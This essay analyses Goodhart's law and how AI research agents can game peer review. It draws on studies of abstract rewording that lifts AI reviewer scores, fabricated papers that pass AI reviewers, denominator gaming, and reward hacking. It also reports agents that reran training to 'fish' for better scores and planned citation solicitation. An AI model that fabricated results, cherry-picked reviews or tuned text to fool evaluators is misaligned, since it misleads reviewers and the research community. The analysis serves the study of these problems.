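When an agent chooses among separate papers, picking the one with the highest score is still a good idea. As it compares more papers, the winner's merit keeps rising, although the score overstates that merit by more and more. When it chooses among rewordings of one paper, the winning score rises similarly but the paper gets no better. An agent that has settled on one finding and keeps polishing the text is closer to the second situation, and Epoch AI's agents were in it when they reran their training.

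*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. An agent that knows the variances can report that its highest-scoring draft out of 100, with a score of 3.55, probably has a merit of 1.77. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent still submits the same draft. Discounting changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, for example when one draft has had five reviews and another has had one.

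The calculation also assumes that huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than merit, the correlation between score and merit becomes negative among the top scores. Experiments can plausibly behave like this. Most results are off by a little, but a bug that leaks the test answers into the training data produces a nearly perfect score. An agent that picks the best of a thousand experiments has a good chance of picking a result produced by such a bug.

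### Extremes, causes and opponents

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and warns that extremal failure is hard to anticipate because the change can be sharp. In papers by human authors, caveats are probably a sign of careful work. But the personas agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied added so many caveats that they made its paper worse.

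In the causal variant, the regulator changes something that affects the metric but not the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses models trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be long, so such a model may learn to score long answers highly, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful researchers may be more likely to release their code, but an agent that adds a code repository to a careless paper doesn't make the research more careful.

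Causal failure can happen even when an agent understands how things work. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a planner may understand the wind perfectly and still slow it down by building too many windmills. Similarly, if thousands of agents choose the same topic because papers on it collect many citations, each paper will receive fewer.

An agent can also change the metric directly, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grade. The plan in the goal tree to email fifty authors and suggest that they cite the paper comes close to this, unless the authors read the paper and find it useful.

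Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under the adversarial variant, in which an agent with a different goal exploits the regulator's metric. In their model, the metric combines the regulator's goal with another feature *X*, and the agent selects for its own goal multiplied by *X*.

*M*ᵣ = *G*ᵣ + *X*

*M*ₐ = *G*ₐ × *X*

Suppose the regulator is a conference, *X* is polish, and a company's agent wants publicity for a product. The agent submits papers that are both promotional and highly polished. The conference accepts high-scoring papers, which favours polish, so the promotion gets in too. The agent's metric may have no correlation with publicity across all possible papers, and it works only because the conference selects afterwards.

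In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the adversarial case, in which a model deliberately manipulates a metric, because its models weren't powerful enough to do so. It warned that its results might not hold for models that were. Epoch AI's agents are now capable of this, as they knowingly inflated their scores.

### Selection without cheating

Campbell's law sounds like a claim about people giving in to temptation. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that research can deteriorate in the same way even if everyone is honest. They simulated 100 laboratories. Each has a power *W*, its probability of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorously it works. Rigour takes time, so a lab begins a study at each time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Carelessness produces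 false positives at the rate

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. At these settings, a lab would publish about 8 new findings over 100 time steps, of which 36% would be false. A lab with an effort of 1 would publish 68, of which 88% would be false. The low-effort lab would also make more true discoveries, 8 compared with 5, but readers couldn't tell which of its findings were true.

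In Smaldino and McElreath's model, one of the older labs closes after each step, and a lab with many publications founds a new one that inherits its methods with occasional small changes. With statistical power fixed and effort free to evolve, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate published findings and made the original lab's penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for a new publication, but effort still collapsed. Making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline, because some careless labs always escaped detection and outpublished the rest.

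The result depends on journals rejecting negative findings and on careers depending on publication counts. It is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its speed. Only 1% of new labs change their effort, usually by about a point, so effort takes many generations of labs to fall from 75.

Smaldino and McElreath also found that, across 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011, real studies in the social and behavioural sciences had an average power of 24% to detect a small effect. Power didn't improve over the period, despite repeated advice to increase it. This fits the idea that incentives outweigh advice, but their model predicts a decline, not just a lack of improvement. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes another model, by Munafò and Higginson, in which researchers who maximise career success run studies with a power of only 10–40%.

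The same kind of selection could act on research agents. Developers can compare versions of a system by the scores of its papers, as Lu and colleagues did with the AI Scientist, and keep whatever scores well. If the automated reviewer can't detect careless experiments, selection will tend to favor careless versions, even if no version tries to cheat. This could happen much faster than in human science, because developers can replace a version within weeks.

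### What it takes to move a citation count

Deliberately gaming a proxy can take very little effort. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment on the *h*-index, which is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own work heavily in them, and put them on a university server. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' *h*-indices on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

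Six fake papers can be enough to inflate an *h*-index. A hypothetical researcher with twenty papers, each cited five times, has an *h*-index of 5. If all six fakes cite all twenty papers, each paper has eleven citations and the index rises to 11, even though the research hasn't changed.

The experimenters wanted to expose the weakness, so their result shows how easily researchers can move the index, but not how often they do. Data on scientific language is better evidence of widespread change. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more frequent in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. Smaldino and McElreath remark that scientists have probably not become 25 times more innovative. Readers can now learn very little from the word "novel", though few of the scientists who used it can have thought they were gaming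 anything.

### Value capture

Rankings can distort an activity without anyone faking a number. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Law schools used to have different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving a local community. Then *US News & World Report* began to rank them, mainly by incoming students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, and most abandoned their missions.

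The administrators may have kept their own values but given in to pressure. Nguyen is more troubled by the applicants. Before the rankings appeared, many used the choice of school to work out what they wanted from a legal career. Afterward, most seemed to assume that they should get into the "best" school, and relied on the rankings to identify it.

Nguyen calls this value capture. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a technology presents a simple version of them, usually a number, and this version comes to dominate the person's decisions without the person adapting it. One of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday with two friends who wore step counters and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps.

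A person can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel any better, and changes the target if they don't still controls the proxy. Capture can also leave a person's stated values intact, as in "application capture". Nguyen describes an academic who would sincerely claim to care about truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citation rate and starts to write more articles like the successful ones.

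If an AI agent's only goal is a number in its instructions, "bad specification" is a better description than "capture by an institution's metric", because the agent never had a richer value for the number to replace. The user has the richer value and is harmed by the bad specification.

But many agents start without a number. Nguyen's definition covers people who haven't yet worked out their values and adopt a metric as a shortcut. An agent that reads "become a recognised researcher" and writes down "100 citations" does something similar. Language models can usually explain why citations aren't the same as good research. An agent that can explain this but still bases every decision on citations behaves like Nguyen's academic, whether or not it has values in any deeper sense.

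DeepSeek-V3.2's relationship scores in the AI Village resemble application capture but don't meet Nguyen's definition, which requires a value that comes from outside, because DeepSeek invented the scores itself. Researchers could test for capture by showing an agent, halfway through a run, that its metric no longer tracks the goal. An agent using the metric only as a proxy would adjust or drop it.

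Nguyen's account of the harm is harder to apply to AI. Nguyen borrows Millgram's idea that people discover which goals suit them by living with them and noticing whether they are engaged or bored. Someone who adopts a ready-made goal and never adjusts it ignores this feedback. An agent working for a user is supposed to fit its goals to the user's life, so the feedback has to come from the user. But the user may be captured too. A researcher whose agent reports citations and followers every day could easily start to want whatever the agent can count.

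### A tendency with exceptions

"Law" is too strong a word for most of these claims. Campbell and Goodhart both described tendencies, and Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Stories about failed indicators are also more memorable than stories about successful ones.

The regressional part is unavoidable because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the extremes. But in the simple model above, choosing separate papers by score still raised the merit of those chosen. How much an indicator degrades depends on the circumstances, and some have held up under a good deal of pressure.

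Campbell named two American indicators that seemed relatively immune to corruption, the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak exception because, by Campbell's account, officials had hardly used it for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. The cost-of-living index is a better one, since officials already used it regularly in government decisions. Campbell didn't explain why the index resisted corruption. A likely reason is that the statisticians who collect the prices are not the people whose performance the index measures, and no single shop can move it much.

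Some proxies have also stayed reliable when developers trained AI agents on them. Wang and colleagues rewarded web agents for completing milestones, and the agents still got much better at whole tasks. Finishing the task earned a separate reward, so an agent couldn't earn as much by completing milestones alone.

According to Huang's estimates for ICLR, growing competition hasn't made the conference's review decisions noisier, but steady agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are choosing the better papers.

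The clearest exception is a formal proof that a computer checks. However hard an agent pursues the checker's approval, only a valid proof will earn it. The cost-of-living index and the web agents' training rewards come closer to this than the *h*-index does, because there are fewer easy ways to raise them without a matching change in what they measure. Fake papers can raise an *h*-index, and writing six of them takes far less work than writing six good ones.

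## Where honest presentation ends and gaming begins

Writing six fake papers to raise an *h*-index is plainly gaming. Most of what an agent does to get a paper accepted is harder to classify, because honest authors also try to persuade. Gaming means raising the chance of recognition without raising merit or helping judges see it more accurately. Running a missing experiment raises merit, so it isn't gaming even if the author does it only to please a reviewer. A better figure doesn't change the merit, but it isn't gaming if it helps reviewers see that merit more accurately.

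When reviewers see a paper's merit more accurately, its score can fall as well as rise. In the earlier example, the imaginary training method worked on three datasets and failed on two. A clear plot would make both results obvious, which helps the author if reviewers had missed the successes and hurts if they had missed the failures. One can therefore check a tactic by imagining it used on a worse paper. Clear writing makes the flaws in a bad argument easier to see. If a tactic helps bad papers as much as good ones, judges learn nothing about merit from it. Clarity is also partly a merit itself, since other researchers have to understand the paper once it is published.

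Choosing a fitting venue is honest for a similar reason. Sakana's team sent its system's negative result to a workshop whose reviewers wanted such results and were qualified to judge them. The workshop was also easier to get into than the main conference, but choosing an easier venue isn't gaming unless the team lets readers think the main conference accepted the paper.

### Two rival tests

The definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing how good the work is, which is what a conference's reviewers are trying to find out. Two other tests don't require that knowledge. The disclosure test is whether a tactic would still work if the judges knew about it. The universality test is whether the institution could still do its job if everyone used the tactic. Both have precursors in Immanuel Kant's ethics.

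The disclosure test catches deception well, but it is too strict when judges would react badly to something harmless. Suppose a researcher whose first language isn't English uses a language model to correct the grammar in a paper. Reviewers who found out might trust the paper less, so the tactic fails the test. Yet the corrected text lets them judge the research more accurately, and a conference would run better if everyone's grammar were correct. The test is too lenient, however, when judges know about a tactic but have no rule that lets them act on it.

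The universality test is too lenient when everyone's efforts cancel out. If every author called their method "novel", reviewers would learn to ignore the word and the conference would work as before, but the authors who did it first would have gained an undeserved advantage. The result also depends on how we describe the tactic. If every scientist followed the rule "submit to NeurIPS", they would overwhelm one conference, but if they all followed the rule "submit to the conference that suits the paper", they would spread the load.

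An agent can ask itself both questions before it acts, so they are useful warnings. If the answers conflict with the definition, the definition is the better guide because it depends directly on whether the judgement became more accurate.

| Tactic | Gaming by the definition? | Works if the judges know? | Institution still works if everyone does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering objections in advance | No, if the answers are real | Yes | Yes |
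| Hedging every claim | Only if it improves the paper's chances | Judges can already see it | No |
| Quoting only the kindest reviewer | Yes | No | More or less, once readers discount it |
| Rewording an abstract to suit an AI reviewer | Yes, unless the new version informs better | Probably not with a human judge | Less well |
| Submitting weak papers in bulk | Yes | Yes, unless there is a limit | No |
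| Fabricating results | Yes | Not with a competent judge | No |

### Objections, caveats and kind reviewers

An author who expects reviewers to ask whether a method works on medical data, and so tests it on medical data, has improved the paper. Conferences encourage this. *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, announced that authors submitting to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, could get private automated feedback before the 2026 deadline. In an earlier pilot at a theory conference, 94% of participants found such feedback helpful. Anticipating objections becomes gaming when the author hides the evidence for an objection instead of answering it. For example, leaving out two datasets on which the method failed would also prevent complaints, but it would give reviewers a less accurate picture of the method.

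Caveats can inform reviewers too. "The method failed on two of five datasets" is useful information, but "results may vary in other settings" is true of almost every paper, so nobody can refute it or learn from it. Filling a paper with sentences like the second protects it from attack without making it better, but this is gaming only if it improves the paper's chances. It apparently didn't for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, so their hedging was just bad writing. The disclosure test doesn't help much here because the caveats are already visible to readers. The universality test is more useful because if every author hedged every claim, a conference could no longer tell its readers which claims to rely on.

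AI reviewers may also penalise honest caveats. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found signs that they give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when human experts had rated those papers about as highly as papers proposing new methods. If the same is true of individual sentences, an agent revising its paper to score higher with such a reviewer would have a reason to cut informative caveats and keep vague ones.

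Asking several reviewers to comment on a draft is good practice, but quoting only the most lenient, as the agents in that experiment came close to doing, misleads the reader. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, as it was with Epoch AI's reruns. A reader who knows how many scores there were can allow for this, so the tactic stops working once the author discloses it. Influencing the choice of official reviewers is more serious, because the conference doesn't know there is anything to correct. NeurIPS warns that it may reject a paper without review if its authors falsely declare conflicts of interest to affect who reviews it.

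### An abstract for an AI reviewer

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI reviewer's score depends on the wording of the abstract. The team used 40 human-written papers rejected by ICLR, 40 machine-written papers rejected by Agents4Science, and 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model reworded each abstract several times, and the team kept the version that an AI reviewer rated highest. In the conference papers, the abstract made up about 3.5% of the text, and the rest stayed the same. The team compared eight AI reviews of each original paper with eight of its reworded version.

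They tried three kinds of rewording: one that kept the meaning, one that replaced the abstract with a new one based on a summary of the paper, and one that overstated the contribution. With the best of the three, the score rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the rejected papers. Among those papers, the average rise on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Even with three attempts per paper, chance would produce a significant rise in at most about 15% of papers, so it doesn't explain the result. The averages leave out papers whose scores didn't rise significantly, so the average gain across all papers must have been smaller.

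The abstracts also worked on AI reviewers that the team hadn't used to select them, though less often. Each abstract took about five minutes and cost $1. The effect was weaker for the *Nature Communications* papers, which are about twice as long. Scores rose significantly for four of the 20 papers with Gemini and for only one with GPT, which is no more than chance would produce.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the new abstracts conveyed the research better. Li and colleagues assumed that merit stayed the same because only the abstract changed, and they didn't have human reviewers compare the versions. The fresh abstracts worked best, and they were written under instructions to be clear and accurate, which a good editor would also ask for.

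Still, most of the evidence points to gaming. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. Human reviewers had already rejected the 40 ICLR papers, so the higher scores moved the AI reviewers further from the human verdict. Li and colleagues also found that the new abstracts were no more fluent. This is weaker evidence, because they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to an older language model, and a precise sentence can be less predictable than a vague one.

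In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite whole papers, and the AI reviewers' scores rose. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Baumann and Pei's team sampled 60 papers at random and that the changes were mostly stylistic, with no new experiments. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. It is unknown whether such edits would also persuade people.

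Li and colleagues' results suggest that the gains wouldn't cancel out if every author did this. The rewording worked on more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Part of that difference may be luck, since a paper with an unusually low first score tends to do better the next time anyway. But if the weakest papers do gain most, scores will bunch together and become worse at separating good papers from bad. Money would matter too, since spending about 17 times as much on one paper, after the cheaper attempt had failed, added roughly another point to its score.

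Some institutions draw the line according to who did the writing. The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track allows authors to use AI on the main text only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. Such a rule forbids a clear, accurate abstract written by AI, but it might permit light rewording meant to get a better review from an AI reviewer.

### Submitting in bulk

AI tools have also made it much easier to make many submissions at once. The US National Institutes of Health reported in the Federal Register (2025) that the tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and it limited how many each investigator can submit per year. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

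A group that completes twenty sound studies can fairly submit them all, but an agent that submits twenty papers it expects reviewers to reject is relying on luck. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If twenty papers each had that chance independently, at least one would get in about 96% of the time (1 − 0.851²⁰), so an agent could easily get a paper in by luck while staying within ICLR's limit for established authors. ICML warns that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers.

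An author can also get more chances at acceptance by splitting one result into several papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* treats failing to cite and discuss one's own closely related submissions as an abuse of peer review. Disclosing those submissions lets reviewers judge how much each paper adds.

### Denominator gaming

Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, describe a scheme in which the extra papers are not even meant to get in. Suppose a conference always accepts 25% of submissions. If it receives four, it accepts one. Now someone adds eight worthless papers, which makes twelve, and the conference accepts three. If reviewers reject all eight fakes, three of the four real papers get in, and each real paper's chance has risen from 25% to 75%. In general,

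acceptance rate for real papers = *α* × (1 + *N*ₐ / *N*ₕ)

where *α* is the conference's fixed acceptance rate, *N*ₐ is the number of fake papers and *N*ₕ is the number of real ones. The author of the fakes benefits by having a few real papers in the pool.

This is a warning, and Shan and colleagues report no case of anyone doing it. They did confirm that agents could write a paper and submit it through OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use. They ran this test once and promptly withdrew the paper.

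The argument assumes that conferences accept a fixed share of papers, and recent evidence for this is mixed. ICML accepted 26.9% of 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and 26.6% of 24,661 in 2026, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICML (2026)). AAAI's submissions also doubled, from 15,532 to 30,948, but AAAI (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 17.5%, compared with an average of 20.6% from 2021 to 2025 in Shan and colleagues' figures. The scheme can still work when the rate falls, as long as the number of acceptances keeps rising. If half of AAAI's submissions had been worthless and reviewers had rejected them all, the real ones would have had a 35% chance of acceptance.

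But a steady acceptance rate doesn't prove that a conference has a quota. The 2025 chairs of NeurIPS say that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and that space played a negligible role compared with scientific merit. If reviewers apply a fixed standard, the rate will stay steady only while the average quality of submissions does. A flood of worthless papers would then lower the rate without improving anyone's chances. The steady rates of past years don't show whether conferences follow a quota or a fixed standard, because most of the growth in submissions presumably came from people submitting real work. Conferences may also fall between the two, since a reviewer who has just read three terrible papers may be kinder to a mediocre one.

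The scheme would also be an inefficient way to improve one's own chances. Doubling the odds of acceptance at NeurIPS in 2025 would have taken more than 21,000 fake papers, and every other author would have benefited too. Under a limit like ICLR's, it would take thousands of false identities as well.

### Papers without experiments

Fabricating results is the clearest case of gaming. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics with invented data and no experiments. Three AI reviewers (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them. The team set two acceptance thresholds by having the same reviewers score 200 real ICLR submissions. The stricter threshold came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Papers above the looser one had an estimated chance of at least 50% of acceptance by human reviewers.

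Fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier methods were the most successful, passing the looser threshold 82.0% of the time and the stricter one 67.0%. Even the least successful of the six approaches passed the stricter threshold 32.0% of the time, so these AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at least as readily as ICLR accepts real ones. All the reviewers were 2025 AI models that couldn't run code or inspect data, and newer models may do better.

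One approach relied mainly on polish, such as consistent terms and tidy captions, and its papers passed the stricter threshold 44.0% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call polish neutral in honest work but manipulative when it makes invented claims more persuasive. The same conclusion follows from the definition, because polish can help reviewers see real merit, but these papers had no real results.

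The o3 reviewer raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the papers, depending on the approach, but still gave acceptance-level scores to between a quarter and a half of those it flagged. o4-mini, which the AI Scientist's automated reviewer also uses, flagged at most 8%. Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check for fabrication in a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The disclosure test assumes that judges who learn of a tactic will act on it. These reviewers only suspected fabrication, but their suspicions had little effect on their scores.

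### Does gaming require intent?

The definition of gaming mentions only effects, though people usually use the word for something deliberate. Jiang and colleagues similarly call unsupported claims scientific misconduct "whether intentional or due to AI hallucination". They hold the human authors fully responsible for checking what an AI system writes.

If the definition of gaming leaves out intent, it covers a researcher whose natural style happens to please AI reviewers and who gets better scores without doing better work. It seems unfair to accuse that person of anything. Whether a tactic games the judges is a separate question from whether anyone deserves blame for it, which depends on what the author knew or could easily have found out. A conference should care about the effect whether or not the author is to blame, because its decisions get worse by the same amount.

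With AI agents, the intent may not be in the model. In one version of Li and colleagues' experiment, the rewording model was instructed only to paraphrase the abstract and keep its meaning, with no mention of a reviewer. The surrounding program then picked the highest-scoring paraphrase. Anyone reading the model's reasoning would probably have found no wish to impress a reviewer, but the process still produced an abstract tuned to impress one. The intent belonged to the people who built the program. Training could have the same effect more slowly if developers reward a model for high-scoring papers and it picks up habits that raise scores without reasoning about them.

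Stated reasoning is better evidence of intent than of its absence. When Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning its training to "fish" for better results, there was little doubt about its purpose. An agent that writes nothing like this may have had no such purpose, or it may not have written down everything that influenced its choice.

A more reliable check is to change the incentive and see what the agent does. For example, a researcher could tell an agent that the reviewer will not see the abstract. If the agent then stops rewording it, the rewording was probably for the reviewer's benefit, whatever reason the agent gave. If it keeps rewording the abstract, the habit may still mislead reviewers and need correcting, but the researcher has less reason to call it cheating.

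## When gaming pays better than good work

An agent that rewords its abstract only when a reviewer will see it is responding to an incentive. The strength of that incentive depends on what the same effort would have achieved if spent on the research. Economists studied such choices long before AI agents existed, mostly by asking what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job.

### Paying for the part that shows

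*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect things the tests don't measure, such as curiosity.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The personal cost of the work depends only on the total, so an hour costs the same whichever task it goes to. The employer has a noisy measure of performance on some of the tasks and pays

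wage = *β* + *α* × measured performance

where *β* is a fixed amount and *α* is the bonus rate. If one task raises measured performance and another doesn't, any bonus above zero draws all the worker's effort to the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worth nothing without it, the best wage of this form has no bonus. They assume that people will work up to a point without a bonus and will divide those hours as the employer asks, so a fixed wage still gets work done. They use the result to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with a deadline bonus would have less reason to take care over details.

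The result requires that the tasks compete for effort. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can help both. For instance, researchers often find what is wrong with an experiment by writing it up clearly.

When an agent has only a prestige goal, its success depends entirely on winning recognition. If its only instruction is to get a paper accepted, for example, merit that reviewers can't see doesn't help it succeed.

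Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and gives each quality of its work a weight:

weight of a quality that the evaluation checks = *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

weight of a quality that it doesn't check = (1 − *λ*)*w*

Here *w* is how much the designer cares about a quality, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and *λ* is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the designer, with *w* = 1 for each, but the evaluation checks only one, with *r* = 1. If *λ* is 0.5 and each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer wants effort split evenly, but the agent spends 80% of its effort on the checked quality.

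Wang and Huang prove that the agent neglects unchecked qualities whenever *λ* is above zero, and they conclude that reward hacking is inevitable. But this conclusion depends largely on their assumptions. A positive *λ* means that the agent already cares about its score for its own sake. Wang and Huang also assume that each piece of effort improves only one quality, which is often false in research.

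Their argument about tools is more distinctive. An agent has to use each tool properly and combine tools properly, so the number of things that can go wrong grows with the number of pairs. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 qualities to check (one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs), and twenty give 210. Evaluation falls behind unless spending on it grows as fast as the number of qualities.

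### Work that counts twice

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) presents a model in which one kind of effort can improve several measures. Its example is a class in which the grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 3.

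If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, no weighting of the marks would make students study. A student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a grading rule under which higher marks never lower the grade can make students study if and only if no such substitution is possible. In that case, a weighted sum of the marks is enough.

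Good research usually improves several things that judges look at. A sound experiment strengthens the results table, the code and the author's answers to reviewers. Misleading results improve only the table, and may make reviewers harder to answer. An agent willing to game a single score might therefore find honest work more efficient when its judges consider several things.

### A threshold for gaming

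Neither of these two older models puts a price on getting caught, but a small model can. Suppose an agent has one unit of effort. It spends a share *s* on appearance, which here means gaming the judges, and the rest on merit. A full unit of effort on merit gives a chance *a* of recognition, and a full unit on appearance gives a chance *b*. Recognition is worth *B*. The judges detect a full unit of gaming with probability *d*, and detection costs the agent *L*. Then

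expected payoff = *B*[*a*(1 − *s*) + *bs*] − *dLs* = *Ba* + *s*[*B*(*b* − *a*) − *dL*]

The agent controls only *s*. If the last bracket is positive, moving effort from merit to appearance always raises the payoff, so gaming pays when

*B*(*b* − *a*) > *dL*

With *B* = 1, *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, the left side is 0.2, so judges have to catch more than 20% of gaming to deter it.

| Case | *B* | *a* | *b* | *L* | Detection needed to deter gaming |
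|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Above 20% |
| The agent gets better at research | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| The agent gets better at research and at gaming | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | Above 20% |
| Recognition is worth three times as much | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Above 60% |
| Detection costs four times as much | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | Above 5% |

Greater ability removes the incentive to game only if it improves the agent's research more than its gaming. If it improves both equally, the threshold doesn't change.

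Because the model adds effort on merit to effort on appearance, an agent does best by putting all its effort into one of them. If a paper needed both, so that its chances depended on merit multiplied by appearance, an agent with no risk of detection would split its effort evenly. Addition is still a fair approximation for judges who see only the text, since AI reviewers have accepted papers with invented results and no merit.

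### Twenty cheap attempts

Repeated attempts can make gaming more successful than good work, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an agent can use the same effort to write either one careful paper with a 30% chance of acceptance or twenty careless ones with a 10% chance each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one careless paper is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

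The calculation overstates the benefit if the papers share a flaw that any competent reviewer would notice, because they will tend to fail together. If all twenty always got the same verdict, the chance of success would still be 10%.

Repetition also gives the judges more chances to catch the author. In the threshold model, *b* is now 0.88 and *a* is 0.3, so the judges need about a 58% chance of catching at least one of the papers to deter the author. If detection is also independent, about a 4% chance per paper is enough. But this assumes that the author bears the full loss for a single detection. If each paper goes out under a different name and the judges only reject the ones they catch, those rejections won't deter the author from sending twenty more.

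### The argument that a capable agent will game

These models show when gaming pays. The claim that a capable agent with a prestige goal will actually game its judges needs five premises:

1. Recognition responds to something besides merit.
2. The agent can find out what that is.
3. Working on it is cheaper than working on merit.
4. The agent counts recognition as success, however it comes about.
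5. Nothing else outweighs the gain.

It is easy to accept that recognition at conferences depends on more than merit, because about half the variation in scores was one reviewer's private opinion. The best objection to the case for gaming is that an agent can't influence luck. Writing differently won't improve a reviewer's mood, though the agent can submit again. Some recognition also depends on merit alone, as when a computer checks a proof.

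With AI reviewers, at least, a paper's score can depend on rhetoric as well as luck. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 ICLR submissions and told two models to rewrite each one without changing its scientific content. The models rewrote each paper in opposite directions along six dimensions, such as claiming novelty more boldly or more cautiously, and five AI reviewers scored the results. Putting more emphasis on the paper's reported comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference.

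But an agent may not be able to tell which approach will work on its own judges. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the reviewer, whom an author usually can't identify. Making all six changes at once helped substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Showing the rewriter a review first didn't consistently work better than having it revise the paper again. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, a 2025 extension of Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach, drops the assumption that agents know how the judging works.

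Changing the appearance of a paper is cheap. Li, Wang and colleagues spent $29,166 on 4,080 rewrites and more than 42,000 reviews, or about $7 for a rewritten paper with ten reviews. By comparison, the agents that spent six days on an open research question had $3,000 each. The rewriting also takes little skill. Baumann and colleagues used four simple prompts with no worked examples, and more scores rose than fell for each of their three AI reviewers.

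The strongest reply to the argument that gaming takes less effort is that good research is becoming easier too. An agent that can run a missing experiment overnight has little reason to hide that it is missing. This reply works best when judges apply a fixed standard. Where authors compete for a limited number of places, better research by everyone raises the standard for acceptance, and *a* may end up no higher than before.

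### Does training teach agents to chase the score?

The premise that agents count recognition as success, however they get it, is more doubtful. A sensible reader takes "get this paper accepted" to mean "by writing a good paper", and the agents that worked on the open research questions mostly behaved as if they read it that way too. But developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks where an automated grader gives the reward. A model could learn from this to do the tasks well or to produce whatever graders reward.

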